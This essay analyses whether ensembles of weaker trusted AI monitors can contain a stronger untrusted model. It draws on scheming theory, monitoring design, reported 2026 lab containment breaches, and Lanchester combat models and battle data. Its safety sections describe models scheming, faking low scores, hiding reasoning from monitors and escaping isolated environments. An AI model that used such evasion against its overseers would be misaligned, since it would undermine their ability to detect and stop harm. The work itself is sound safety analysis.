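# Can many weaker trusted AI models contain a single stronger untrusted one?

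## What would it mean for weaker models to contain a stronger one?

Trusted monitoring is an AI safety method in which a weaker AI model checks the work of a more capable one. The models' developers are confident that the weaker model is not working against them, but they lack that confidence about the stronger one. Both are usually large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can now write software and run commands on a computer for long stretches with little supervision. A company that gives such a model access to its own systems needs to be able to notice and stop harmful actions. Other models can read everything it does, which people cannot, and weak models are cheap enough to run in large numbers. The question is whether many weak models together could stop harmful actions that a single one could not.

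By late 2026 this had become a practical problem. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. A mathematician at Anthropic used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mills's sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, some of whom think the problem can be fixed. The companies' own statements support the report. OpenAI conceded in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that during internal security tests its models got past the controls around them and into another company's systems. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that in September OpenAI paused training of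 its most advanced models and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had limited its own use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage in which Amodei attributes that delay to a higher standard of security and alignment and says no incident prompted it.

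### Why trust tends to come with weakness

Much of the vocabulary comes from Buck Shlegeris's *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* (2023). A trusted model is one whose makers are confident that it is not working against them. An untrusted model is a more capable one that may be well behaved but might be working against its makers, who can't show that it isn't.

The worry is scheming, where a model behaves well while that serves it and acts against its makers when it expects to succeed. Good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence of safety, since a scheming model would also pass. Shlegeris proposes testing a model's ability to scheme rather than its intentions. The makers train the model on questions about how a hostile AI should plan and about its own circumstances, such as how much of the code it writes is read by a human before running, and then score it on new questions.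 A model that still does badly is very unlikely to be able to scheme. Shlegeris also thinks a model would struggle to fake a low score, because the examiners know the right answers and can train the model towards them.

Readers of the post found two weaknesses in this argument. The test assumes that a scheming model must plan in a single pass of computation, but one commenter pointed out that a more advanced model could spread its planning over many passes. Shlegeris agreed that the argument fails for models with private scratch space. Another commenter noted that human writing is full of deception, so a model might learn to deceive by imitation even if it couldn't invent deception itself. Neither objection seems fatal for a weak enough model, but together they lower the level of ability at which anyone should feel sure that a model isn't scheming.

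AI labs still rely on the same reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misaligned models with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists among its limitations that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

If developers trust a model because it is weak, the best trusted model can never be much more capable than the level at which scheming becomes feasible, however capable the best untrusted model gets. So the gap between them should grow with each new generation. Shlegeris allows that a better way of telling what a model is really trying to do would make the distinction between trusted and untrusted models obsolete. Until someone finds one, a company can give its trusted models better tools and more time, and run more of them.

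### What a monitor sees and what it can do

A monitor is a model that reads another model's actions or output and rates how suspicious they are. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes a monitor that is less capable than the model it monitors and fails tests of scheming ability. The monitor receives each output along with the task and its context, and returns a score.

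Monitors can have more than output to go on. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, interviewed 25 experts for a report that it summarises in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* The institute distinguishes four things that overseers can examine:

- the model's internal activations, meaning the numbers inside the network as it computes
- its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts
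- its actions on the outside world
- the messages it exchanges with other AI systems

Only a model's actions are certain to remain visible. A model that reasoned entirely in its internal state would leave no chain of thought to read. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant and whether monitoring actions alone would be enough to prevent harm.

A suspicious score has to trigger a response. In Shlegeris's example, an untrusted model proposes commands, and a trusted model reviews each one and occasionally passes one to a human before it runs. Developers can also block an action, undo it afterwards, or have the model replace a suspicious answer with a new one. Which of these is possible depends on how fast the monitor works. The monitor that OpenAI described in early 2026 checked its coding agents' actions after they happened, and SecurityBrief noted that a faster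 one might eventually check actions before they took effect. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), by November OpenAI was training its models without an internet connection, with a monitor that stops the work automatically if a model reaches the internet anyway. The site also reported a mechanism that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which is fast for a person but slow for a computer.

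Developers tend to monitor models in layers. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with probes on a model's activations, then uses another model to review its behaviour, an agent to investigate, and humans to respond. The summer's breach, which affected the AI company Hugging Face, showed that isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models on their own, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported. Isolation was supposed to make some of this monitoring unnecessary, but OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools.

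There is some evidence that monitoring works. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways. The company's tests had missed this behavior, but monitoring during a limited internal release caught it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. However, the model was probably being too persistent rather than trying to avoid detection, so this is weaker evidence that monitoring would catch a model that was trying to hide.

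Human review is a weaker safeguard than it may look. Shlegeris distinguishes untrusted models that are less capable than a person from those that are more capable. When the model is more capable, a monitor may correctly flag a command and the human reviewer may still approve it because they cannot see what is wrong with it.

### How much containment is enough

Containment means detecting and stopping the untrusted model's harmful actions so that it doesn't cause serious harm. It is a matter of degree, measured by the chance that a harmful action is stopped and the rate of false alarms, which are harmless actions that a monitor flags as harmful. Both measures are needed because a monitor that flags everything would stop every harmful action, but also all useful work.

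Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high for a monitor to be practical. SecurityBrief reported that over five months, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them triggered by staff who were deliberately testing the system. That is at most one alert in 10,000 runs. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced at least 100,000 alerts on the same traffic.

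No real conversation reached the top severity level in that time. This could mean that nothing so serious happened, or that the monitor missed it. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, but that only tests it against things people had noticed.

Computing power also limits how many weaker models can be used. OpenAI's newer monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If a small model could read an action using 1% of the computing power the large model used to produce it, that extra 20% would allow twenty readings. "Many" weaker models may therefore mean dozens on every action, with thousands reserved for the few actions that look worst.

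Containment depends on how the company responds to a caught action, as well as on how often the monitor catches one. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions, and the company blocks each one but lets the model keep running. If the model makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of getting past the monitor, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If the company instead shuts the model down at the first catch, a harmful action gets through only if the monitor misses the first attempt, which has a 1% chance of happening.

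Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* for putting a number on the chance that oversight fails, as engineers do for other dangerous technologies. They cite American limits of one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. Nobody has agreed on a comparable limit for AI. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether a developer loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can see inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. Monitors are a fallback, because they would have little to catch if all of that went well.

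### Measuring the capability gap

The capability gap is how much more able the untrusted model is than its monitors, either in general or at the task in question. To measure it, Engels and colleagues borrow the Elo rating from chess, a score for players in two-sided contests. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the stronger side leads by some gap, then

weaker side's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

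| Gap in Elo points | Weaker side's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

Each 400-point increase in the Elo gap multiplies the odds against the weaker side by ten, so the weaker side wins one game in 11 at a gap of 400 points and one in 101 at 800. A monitor wins by catching the harmful action.

The gap between two models in general ability can differ from the gap between them at a particular task. A toddler and a slightly older toddler will both lose every game of chess to any competent player, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw, even if one is much cleverer at other things. Engels and colleagues therefore give each model separate ratings for evading oversight and for providing it. Some tasks favour the overseer, which may then be able to compete with a model that is well ahead in general ability. Their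 experiments suggest that this advantage varies a lot from task to task.

By the same formula, a group of weak monitors that together equalled one strong model would still lose half the time. To hold the chance of failure in a single contest to one in 10,000, the monitors would need a lead of about 1,600 points. Containing a stronger model could therefore take many more weaker models than equalling it, unless the task itself favours the defence.

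### Three ways numbers might help

Using many monitors could help because only one of them has to catch the untrusted model. If ten monitors each spot a given harmful action 9% of the time and err independently, there is a 61% chance that at least one will spot it. But false alarms also add up. If each monitor flags 1% of harmless actions, and a flag from any one is enough, the group flags nearly 10% of them.

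Pooling opinions instead means taking a vote or an average, so no single monitor can raise the alarm alone. If three monitors are each right 70% of the time, again independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, on harmless actions as well as harmful ones. Pooling reduces errors that differ from one monitor to the next. Neither pooling nor letting any one monitor raise the alarm helps with a shared blind spot, a kind of harmful action that every monitor misses.

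Many weak opponents might also wear down a stronger one. A large force of poor soldiers can beat a small force of good ones, because each loss leaves the small force weaker for the rest of the fight. This is the most hopeful comparison for anyone relying on numbers. In one version of Lanchester's equations, a mathematical model of combat from the First World War, a force's strength grows with the square of its size. But the comparison only applies if the stronger opponent loses something each time a weaker one engages it.

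## How much quality can numbers offset in Lanchester's equations?

In *Aircraft in Warfare*, Lanchester (1916) set out to explain why armies gain so much by concentrating their whole force at one point. He was an engineer writing about aeroplanes, but his equations apply to any fight in which two sides wear each other down. According to *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992), the American naval lieutenant J. V. Chase had derived the main result in 1902, but the US Navy kept his paper classified until 1972. M. Osipov derived it independently in Russia in 1915.

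### The square law

Suppose R red units fight G green units, and every unit can fire at any enemy. Each green unit removes g reds per unit of time, and each red unit removes r greens. These rates are the two sides' effectiveness. Then

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Dividing the first equation by the second eliminates time and leaves rR dR = gG dG, which integrates to

rR² − gG² = constant

This quantity can't change sign during the battle. If it starts out positive, only the greens can reach zero, so the reds win. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, which is the square law.

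*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives an example in which red has twice as many units as green, but each green unit is three times as effective. If there are 200 reds and 100 greens, and red's effectiveness r is 1, red's strength is 200² = 40,000 and green's is 3 × 100² = 30,000. The difference stays at 10,000 throughout the battle, so red wins with 100 units left.

An example of Lanchester's helps explain the square. If one machine-gunner does as much damage as 16 riflemen, it takes 250 gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, rather than the 63 you get by dividing 1,000 by 16. With 250 gunners, four riflemen fire at each gunner, so each gunner lasts a quarter as long as a rifleman would and does the work of four riflemen instead of 16.

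Extra units fire more shots and spread the enemy's fire over more targets. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force is its total effectiveness multiplied by the number of units in it. A unit that never fires therefore still adds strength, provided the enemy can't tell it from the others. For example, ten fighters and ten decoys are twice as strong as the ten fighters alone.

A common mistake with this formula is to convert quality into numbers before squaring. MacKay describes courses that count 1,000 troops and 20 tanks, each tank worth 30 men, as 1,600 units, and square that to get 2,560,000. The correct strength is 1,600 × 1,020, or 1,632,000, because the enemy has only 1,020 targets to shoot at.

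### Why a divided force loses its advantage

The reds in MacKay's example win only if they fight together. Suppose the 100 greens can fight them one group of 100 at a time. The first battle reduces green's strength from 30,000 to 20,000, which leaves 82 greens. The second reduces it to 10,000, which leaves 58. All 200 reds are lost, although with the same quality on each side they would have won with half their force intact if they had fought together.

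If a force is split into n equal groups and the enemy fights them one at a time, the force's strength is divided by n. Lanchester used this to calculate how much strength fleets or armies lose by staying apart. An army of 50,000 could fight armies of 40,000 and 30,000 to a draw, one after the other, because 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies combined first, they would have nearly twice the strength of the larger one.

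If the reds arrive one at a time, n equals R and their strength falls from rR² to rR. Their strength still grows with their numbers, but only in proportion.

Lanchester thought most ancient combat worked like this. A man with a sword fights the man in front of him, and the extra men on the larger side wait behind the line. The two sides then lose units in a fixed proportion, g reds for every r greens, so the constant quantity is

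rR − gG = constant

This is the linear law, in which strength is effectiveness times numbers. It also describes unaimed fire, such as artillery shelling an area where the enemy is hiding. There, losses depend on how many guns are firing and on how many targets the area contains:

dR/dt = −gGR

dG/dt = −rRG

Dividing one by the other gives the linear law again. A larger force fires more shells, but it also gives the enemy more targets, so the second benefit of numbers disappears.

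Which of two forces wins can therefore depend on the range at which they fight. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners against 1,200 riflemen, with each gunner again worth 16 rifles. At long range, where both sides fire into an area, the gunners win with a strength of 1,600 against 1,200. At short range, where everyone can pick a target, the riflemen win with a strength of 1,440,000 against 160,000. The riflemen should close the distance even if they lose half their men doing it, since the remaining 600 would still have a strength of 360,000 against the gunners' 160,000.

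### The break-even rule

Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, used a more general model that contains both laws. Losses depend on the number of units shooting, raised to a power p, and on the number of units in the target force, raised to a power s:

dR/dt = −gGᵖRˢ

dG/dt = −rRᵖGˢ

Dividing and integrating as before, rRᵃ − gGᵃ stays constant, where a = 1 + p − s. This a is the numbers exponent. Aimed fire has p = 1 and s = 0, so a = 2, and unaimed fire has p = 1 and s = 1, so a = 1. (MacKay's text prints an exponent of 0 for unaimed fire. That must be a slip, because his own formula gives 1.)

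The two sides are equal when rRᵃ = gGᵃ. If each strong unit is q times as effective as each weak one, the weak side breaks even when

weak units per strong unit = q^(1/a)

| Numbers exponent a | q = 3 | q = 9 | q = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 1.7 | 3 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 22 |
| 1 (linear law) | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 23 | 720 |

The exponent matters far more when the quality gap is large. Matching each strong unit takes about one more weak unit under the linear law than under the square law when q = 3, and 90 more when q = 100.

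Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, as MacKay reports it, suggests that the exponent a can be below 1 in practice, with p = 0.45 and s = 0.75 giving a = 0.7. If a falls to 0, no numerical advantage can offset lower quality. This happens when p = 0 and s = 1, because each side then shrinks by a percentage that depends on its enemies' effectiveness, not their number.

The value of q covers endurance as well as firepower, because a unit that is harder to remove lowers the other side's effectiveness. Chase's version of the equations treats the two separately. Hughes explains that for a fleet with half as many ships to match the larger one, each ship must hit twice as hard and withstand twice as much. Together these give q = 4, which is what the square law requires of a side outnumbered two to one.

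Under the square law, a force below the break-even number inflicts disproportionately small losses. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (Slavík and Švígler, 2026) gives formulas for the losses on each side. A force with half the break-even number removes 13% of the enemy before it is wiped out, and one with 90% of the number removes 56%. A force that exceeds break-even by 10% wins with about 42% of its own units left, and one with double the number keeps 87%.

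Most of the gain from adding units therefore comes near the break-even number, so spreading a force thinly wastes units. Slavík and Švígler consider a commander who must divide a force among several battles to inflict the most losses. If there aren't enough units to win every battle, the best plan gives each one either nothing or exactly the break-even number, with at most one exception. Choosing which battles to supply is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case.

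### One strong unit against a crowd

These equations treat an army's size as a quantity that shrinks smoothly. That is reasonable for thousands of soldiers, but Lanchester warned that a law based on averages does not hold rigidly for small numbers. The equations are least reliable when one side is a single strong unit, because its size can't shrink gradually from one to zero.

The alternative is to let chance decide which side loses the next unit. In *Discrete Lanchester attrition models*, Hankin (2024) considers two fleets of equally good ships, where the chance that a side loses the next ship equals the other side's share of all the ships still afloat. If the ships differ in quality, each side's number of ships is weighted by their effectiveness. In *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, Kearney and Martin (2019) derive exact winning probabilities for this kind of fight,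 including fights in which strength doesn't rise in proportion to numbers.

With only one unit on the strong side, their result becomes very simple. If k weak units are attacking together, the strong unit removes one of them before it falls with probability q/(q+k). To survive, it has to do this against N attackers, then against N − 1, and so on down to the last:

chance of surviving N together = q/(q+1) × q/(q+2) × … × q/(q+N)

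If the weak units come singly, it always faces one opponent, so

chance of surviving N singly = (q/(q+1))ᴺ

If q = 9, the strong unit wins nine duels out of ten. When attackers fight it together, it survives two of them 74% of the time, three 55% and four 38%, so a group of four is more likely than not to win. When they attack one at a time, the group needs seven, because the strong unit still survives six slightly more than half the time.

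In a duel, q is the odds in the stronger unit's favour, so it can be converted into an Elo rating difference. An 800-point lead corresponds to q = 100.

| q | How the weak units attack | Break-even in the smooth equations | Crowd becomes the favourite | Crowd wins at least 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Together | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 9 | Singly | 9 | 7 | 44 |
| 100 | Together | 10 | 12 | 32 |
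| 100 | Singly | 100 | 70 | 463 |

Chance makes the fight harder for a crowd that attacks together and easier for one that attacks singly. In the smooth equations a lone unit weakens as it takes damage, but when chance is included it fights at full strength until it falls, so a crowd attacking together needs a few more members. When the attackers come singly, a unit with q = 9 removes nine of them on average before it loses. A few very long runs raise that average, and in just over half of fights the unit loses to one of the first seven attackers.

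These corrections do not change the exponents. To be more likely than not to win, the crowd needs about 1.2√q members if they attack together and about 0.7q if they attack one at a time.

Raising a crowd's chance of winning from just over 50% to 99% takes a little under three times as many members if they attack together, and more than six times as many if they attack one at a time. At high levels of confidence, attacking together therefore reduces the number of members needed by more than the break-even rule suggests.

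Chance also matters less as both sides grow, so a numerical ratio that is safe for a large force can give a small one only slightly better than even odds. In MacKay's example, red has twice the numbers and green has three times the effectiveness, and the smooth equations predict that red always wins, at any scale. When chance is included, two reds beat one green 55% of the time. Kearney and Martin's approximation for larger forces puts red's chance at about 75% for 20 against 10 and about 98% for 200 against 100.

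### When a crowd gets in its own way

Attacking together assumes that every member of the crowd can engage at once. That assumption gets harder to defend as the crowd grows. MacKay considers a "target-rich environment", in which a few very effective greens face a huge number of reds. Each green always has a target nearby, but there are too few greens for the reds to make their numbers tell. In the early part of the battle, with R₀ for the number of reds at the start,

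dR/dt = −gG × R/R₀

dG/dt = −rG

The second equation matters most because it no longer contains R. Each green faces only the danger that a single red would pose, however many reds there are.

Suppose ten greens meet 1,000 reds, and each green is 1,000 times as effective as a red. Under the square law, 316 reds would be enough to break even, so red should win comfortably. In MacKay's version, where the reds can't all engage at once, the greens have lost only two or three of their ten by the time the reds are down to 100. Even if all the remaining reds could then engage at once, their square-law strength would be 10,000 against about 59,000 for the greens.

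MacKay notes that green may still lose. As the reds thin out, they stop crowding each other, and the aimed-fire equations then apply. With q = 300 instead of 1,000, 223 reds would remain when half the greens had gone, which is enough for red to win from there under the square law. The target-rich case therefore moves the contest much closer to the linear law, even though everyone is aiming, but it doesn't always reverse the result.

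A cap on how many can attack at once has the same effect when the crowd faces a lone strong unit. With q = 100, a crowd needs 12 units to be more likely to win than lose if all can attack at once, and 70 if only one can. If five can attack at a time, with the others replacing them as they fall, it needs 17. This small increase over 12 suggests that a crowd doesn't need every unit attacking at once when the quality gap is moderate. With q = 10,000, the crowd needs 118 units if all can attack at once, but about 1,390 if only five can. Once the crowd is much larger than the cap, the number it needs again grows in proportion to q.

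Kearney and Martin describe a smoother version of this cap. They let a force's combat strength rise in proportion to its numbers while the force is small, then level off as it grows. Small forces then follow the square law, and larger ones gradually shift to the linear law. If we measure the numbers exponent with a few units, we may therefore overestimate what a few hundred would achieve.

### Salvos and the defensive threshold

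Lanchester's equations also assume that every shot does a little damage. Missiles don't work like that, because a ship can shoot them down. Hughes built his salvo model for this case. Both sides fire a batch of missiles at the same moment, and

ships disabled = (accurate missiles fired − missiles intercepted) / hits needed to disable one ship

The defence stops every missile up to its limit, and every missile beyond that limit hits. The result can't fall below zero or exceed the number of ships present.

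Suppose one strong ship can intercept ten missiles per salvo and withstand one hit but not two, and each weak ship fires one accurate missile. Ten weak ships do no damage and eleven score only one hit, but twelve disable the strong ship in a single salvo.

The threshold also makes a divided force much worse off. Under the linear law, units that attack one at a time are inefficient, but enough of them eventually win. A thousand weak ships attacking in groups of ten would never hit this ship if it could replenish its interceptors between attacks.

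For two fleets of the same general kind, numbers matter even more than in the square law. Hughes finds that if one side has twice as many ships, each ship on the other side needs twice the striking power, twice the defensive power and twice the staying power to keep the exchange even. When he varied the ships' characteristics, numbers were consistently the most valuable, while the ranking of the other three changed from case to case.

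Salvos, however, can remove the advantage that the square law gives the larger side. That advantage builds up over time, because early losses weaken the smaller side's later fire. If both sides can deliver a crippling blow at the same time, there is no later fire to weaken. Hughes illustrates this with the rough record of aircraft carriers in 1942, when one carrier's aircraft could be expected to disable one enemy carrier. If three carriers and two carriers attack each other simultaneously, the larger side disables both opponents but loses two of its own. Under continuous fire, it would lose the equivalent of 0.76 of a carrier.

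The order of attack can matter more than numbers or quality. If the three carriers find their opponents first, they disable both and lose nothing. If the two carriers strike first, the one remaining opponent cannot beat them. Hughes concludes that when both sides can do far more damage than they can absorb, success depends mostly on scouting, the ability to find and track the enemy before it can attack.

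Near the defensive threshold, the average result of a salvo is also a poor guide to what will happen. Armstrong's *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* adds chance to the salvo equations and finds that the average number of surviving ships can be highly misleading by itself. Suppose 20 weak ships fire at the strong ship in the earlier example, and each missile has a 50% chance of being accurate. On average ten are accurate, the most the defence can stop, so the basic equation predicts no damage. But the number varies between salvos, so at least one missile gets through 41% of the time, and a quarter of all salvos disable the ship.

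## What have battles, ant wars and simulated armies shown about numbers against quality?

The number of weaker units needed to match a stronger one depends heavily on the numbers exponent. Lanchester got his exponents by reasoning about how people fight. Analysts have since tried to estimate them from records of real battles, and biologists have run related tests on animals. Most of the estimates are well below 2.

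### Land battles

The best-known test of the square law is also the most favourable to it. In 1954 J. H. Engel took the daily record of American troop strength on Iwo Jima, a Japanese island that US forces captured in 1945 after 36 days of fighting, and found the effectiveness values that made the square law fit it best. The fit was very good, and Samz confirmed it in 1972 with other records. According to Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, Stymfal reanalysed the battle in 2022 using the square law and two others.

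| Law | Numbers exponent | Variation explained | Variation left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Linear | 1 | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 94.1% | 5.9% |

The logarithmic law is the case in which numbers can't make up for quality at all. The square law clearly fits best here, but the logarithmic law still explains 94% of the variation, more than the linear law does. The American force shrank fairly steadily once it was ashore, so almost any equation for a steadily shrinking force will fit its record.

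Nobody measured the soldiers' effectiveness separately, either, so the casualty totals fit both the linear law and the square law. Nearly all of the roughly 21,500 Japanese defenders died, and the Americans had more than 20,000 dead and wounded. Under the linear law, losses of about one for one mean that the two sides' soldiers were about equally effective. Under the square law, equally effective Americans would have lost far fewer men, because they had more than three times the numbers, so in Engel's fit each defender was about five times as effective as each attacker. The defenders were in bunkers and tunnels, which makes the square-law reading easier to believe.

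The Ardennes and Kursk are harder tests because the records cover both sides day by day. The Ardennes was Germany's last big offensive in the west, in the winter of 1944–45, and Kursk was a battle between German and Soviet tank armies in July 1943. Bracken found that the linear law fitted the Ardennes best. Three years later, Fricker reanalysed the same campaign and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. The Dupuy Institute, which builds databases of past battles, says that Lanchester's equations failed on both campaigns.

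Turkes and Lucas tried to improve the equations' fit to the Battle of Kursk by splitting the battle into phases and weighting different kinds of force differently. According to Liang and colleagues, neither change produced a statistically significant fit. Each side's effectiveness seemed to change during the battle, perhaps because of the terrain and because commanders adapted. The failure at Kursk is therefore evidence against constant effectiveness, but it provides little evidence about whether the exponent is high or low.

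Liang and colleagues propose a model that forecasts troop strength at Kursk and Iwo Jima better than the square law does. In its simplest form, it assumes that a force will lose the same percentage tomorrow as it lost today, and it uses no information about the enemy. That may be a sensible way to forecast a battle already under way, but it can't show how much numbers matter. Its better forecasts also count slightly against the square law, which does take the enemy's numbers into account.

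### What happens when analysts pool many battles

The ratio of forces varies little within a single battle, so it helps to pool data from many battles. Hartley did this and, according to MacKay, estimated an exponent of about 0.7. If this estimate is right, numbers matter even less than the linear law implies.

Pooling has a trap of its own, though, which analysts call the constant fallacy. Effectiveness may stay constant during each battle, but it doesn't follow that it is the same in every battle. Suppose three battles all follow the square law exactly, and that in each of them the weaker side brought just enough troops to break even:

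| Weaker side | Stronger side | Quality ratio q | Weaker side's losses per enemy loss at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 100 | 4 | 2 |
| 300 | 100 | 9 | 3 |

An analyst who assumes the same q for all three battles will find that the larger force does worse the more it outnumbers its enemy, and that the best-fitting exponent is 0, although the true exponent in every battle is 2.

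The example is extreme, but its mechanism is realistic. Commanders with poor troops avoid battle unless they have many, and commanders with good troops accept worse odds. This would push pooled estimates such as Hartley's below the true value. The bias could also run the other way, if rich countries tend to field armies that are both larger and better. I can only guess that the first effect is more common, since no commander has to offer battle when the odds are hopeless.

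Daily loss totals cause a different problem. If both sides' numbers rise and fall together, the data can be used to estimate only the sum of the two powers in Bracken's general model, but the exponent depends on their difference. Daily totals also mix many separate fights. Suppose an air force always sends one patrol of ten aircraft against each enemy formation. Extra patrols let it fight more formations per day, but no formation ever faces more than ten aircraft, so the totals will look linear even if every fight follows the square law.

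### Air combat

Fighters can converge on an enemy from any direction, so air combat might seem the best place to find the square law. Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, looked for it in the summer and autumn of 1940, when the Luftwaffe, the German air force, attacked Britain and the RAF's Fighter Command defended it. They compared each day's losses with the number of sorties on each side, a sortie being one flight by one aircraft. For 14 August to 30 October the best fit was

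British losses ∝ G^1.2

German losses ∝ G^0.9

where G is the number of German sorties. British sorties appear in neither formula. If the Germans flew twice as many sorties, British losses went up 2.3 times and German losses 1.9 times, and on this fit it made no difference to either how many fighters the British sent up.

The fit was better for British losses than for German ones, and better before 15 September than afterwards, when losses per sortie fell sharply.

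With formulas like these, the two sides can have different exponents. A side's exponent is 1, plus the power its numbers are raised to in the formula for the enemy's losses, minus the power they are raised to in the formula for its own. For the Luftwaffe that is 1 + 1.2 − 0.9, or 1.3, and for the RAF it is 1. A wider comparison of air campaigns also gives 1.3 for the Luftwaffe, but 0.8 for the RAF. For the air war in the Pacific it gives 1.3 for the Americans and 0.9 for the Japanese, so none of these exponents is close to 2.

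An exponent below 1 means that a force does better when it splits up. At 0.8, dividing the RAF into ten equal parts fighting separately would have raised its total strength by 58%, whereas under the square law the same split would have cut it by 90%. RAF commanders argued at the time over whether to assemble a "Big Wing" of several squadrons before attacking or send squadrons up as soon as they were ready. On these figures, the Big Wing gained nothing in the exchange of losses. Massing did help the Luftwaffe, since a ten-way split would have halved its strength, but it helped much less than the square law predicts.

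The use of daily totals could explain some of this, for the reasons above. Records of individual engagements over Vietnam are less open to that objection, and they also indicate that concentration can hurt one side. The difference between 0.8 and 1 is too uncertain to rely on. It looks much more certain that air combat is lopsided and falls some way short of the square law.

The lopsidedness also makes any fixed exchange rate between numbers and quality unreliable. Suppose the RAF and the Luftwaffe were evenly matched at some size in 1940, and the Luftwaffe then doubled. With exponents of 1.3 and 0.8, the RAF would have had to roughly triple to match it. So a ratio that is safe in a small battle may not be safe in a large one, even if neither side's quality changes.

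Helmbold (1971), in *Air Battles and Ground Battles*, thought it a reasonable hypothesis that losses follow one pattern in all armed combat, and asked for more data. The later estimates are compatible with that hypothesis, since the exponents for land and air battles in this section run from about 0.7 to 1.3, apart from Iwo Jima.

### RAND's case for cheap aircraft

By contrast, Burdette (2026) advises the US military to look for ways to use AI that exploit large numbers, and bases part of the argument on the square law. The American research institute RAND published the report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, in January.

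ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes a report whose historical example is the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, against the propeller-driven American P-51 Mustang. The jet was roughly nine times as lethal, but under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would have offset that advantage. The report suggests that nine to one is about the best any side can expect against a sophisticated opponent, so three times the numbers would generally be enough.

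ScienceBlog also describes a battle between 300 superb autonomous fighters and 950 cheaper drones, with the same ninefold gap, and says the drones win every time. Under the square law, they would win with about 304 drones left. Under the linear law, the fighters would destroy all the drones, and 194 fighters would survive. With an exponent of 1.3, the highest in the air campaigns above, 177 fighters would survive.

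I think the two bodies of work really do disagree about how much numbers matter in air combat. RAND's analysts assume the square law and work out its consequences, whereas Johnson and MacKay started with losses and asked which law fitted them. The Me 262 is an awkward example to use in support of the square law, because it fought in the same war as the aircraft in Johnson and MacKay's data.

RAND's case is stronger for future drones than for the aircraft of 1945. Pilots in the 1940s had to find one another by eye, and many never got into the fight. If drones share what they see, a far larger share of them might fight at once, as the square law requires, but no battle has yet tested this.

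"Nine to one" is also ambiguous. Under the square law, the number of weak aircraft lost for each strong one is q divided by the numerical ratio, so the kill ratio equals q only when the sides are equal in number. If jets achieved nine to one while outnumbered three to one, q would be 27 and the Mustangs would need 5.2 aircraft per jet to break even. ScienceBlog describes its imaginary fighters as killing nine enemies for every loss, but in its example the drones lose only 2.2 aircraft for each fighter they destroy.

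The exponent matters even more once cost comes in. RAND estimates that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20. If the J-20 had the full ninefold advantage, matching it would take:

| Numbers exponent | Cheap aircraft per J-20 | Cost compared with the J-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.64 |
| 1.3 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.9 |
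| 0.8 | 15.6 | 3.3 |

These figures are rough because they assume both sides have the same exponent, which the air data contradict. The cheap force is the better buy if the exponent is above about 1.4. A smaller quality gap would lower that threshold, and if the quality advantage were less than 4.7 to 1, the cheap aircraft would be the better buy even under the linear law.

The war itself doesn't settle the argument, because the Allies had so many more aircraft that they should have won under either law. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Coming of the German Jets*, Germany's conventional fighters were inferior to the P-51 and outnumbered six or eight to one by April 1944. A shortage of pilots and aircraft delayed the Luftwaffe's first jet fighter wing until later that year.

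### Open and broken ground

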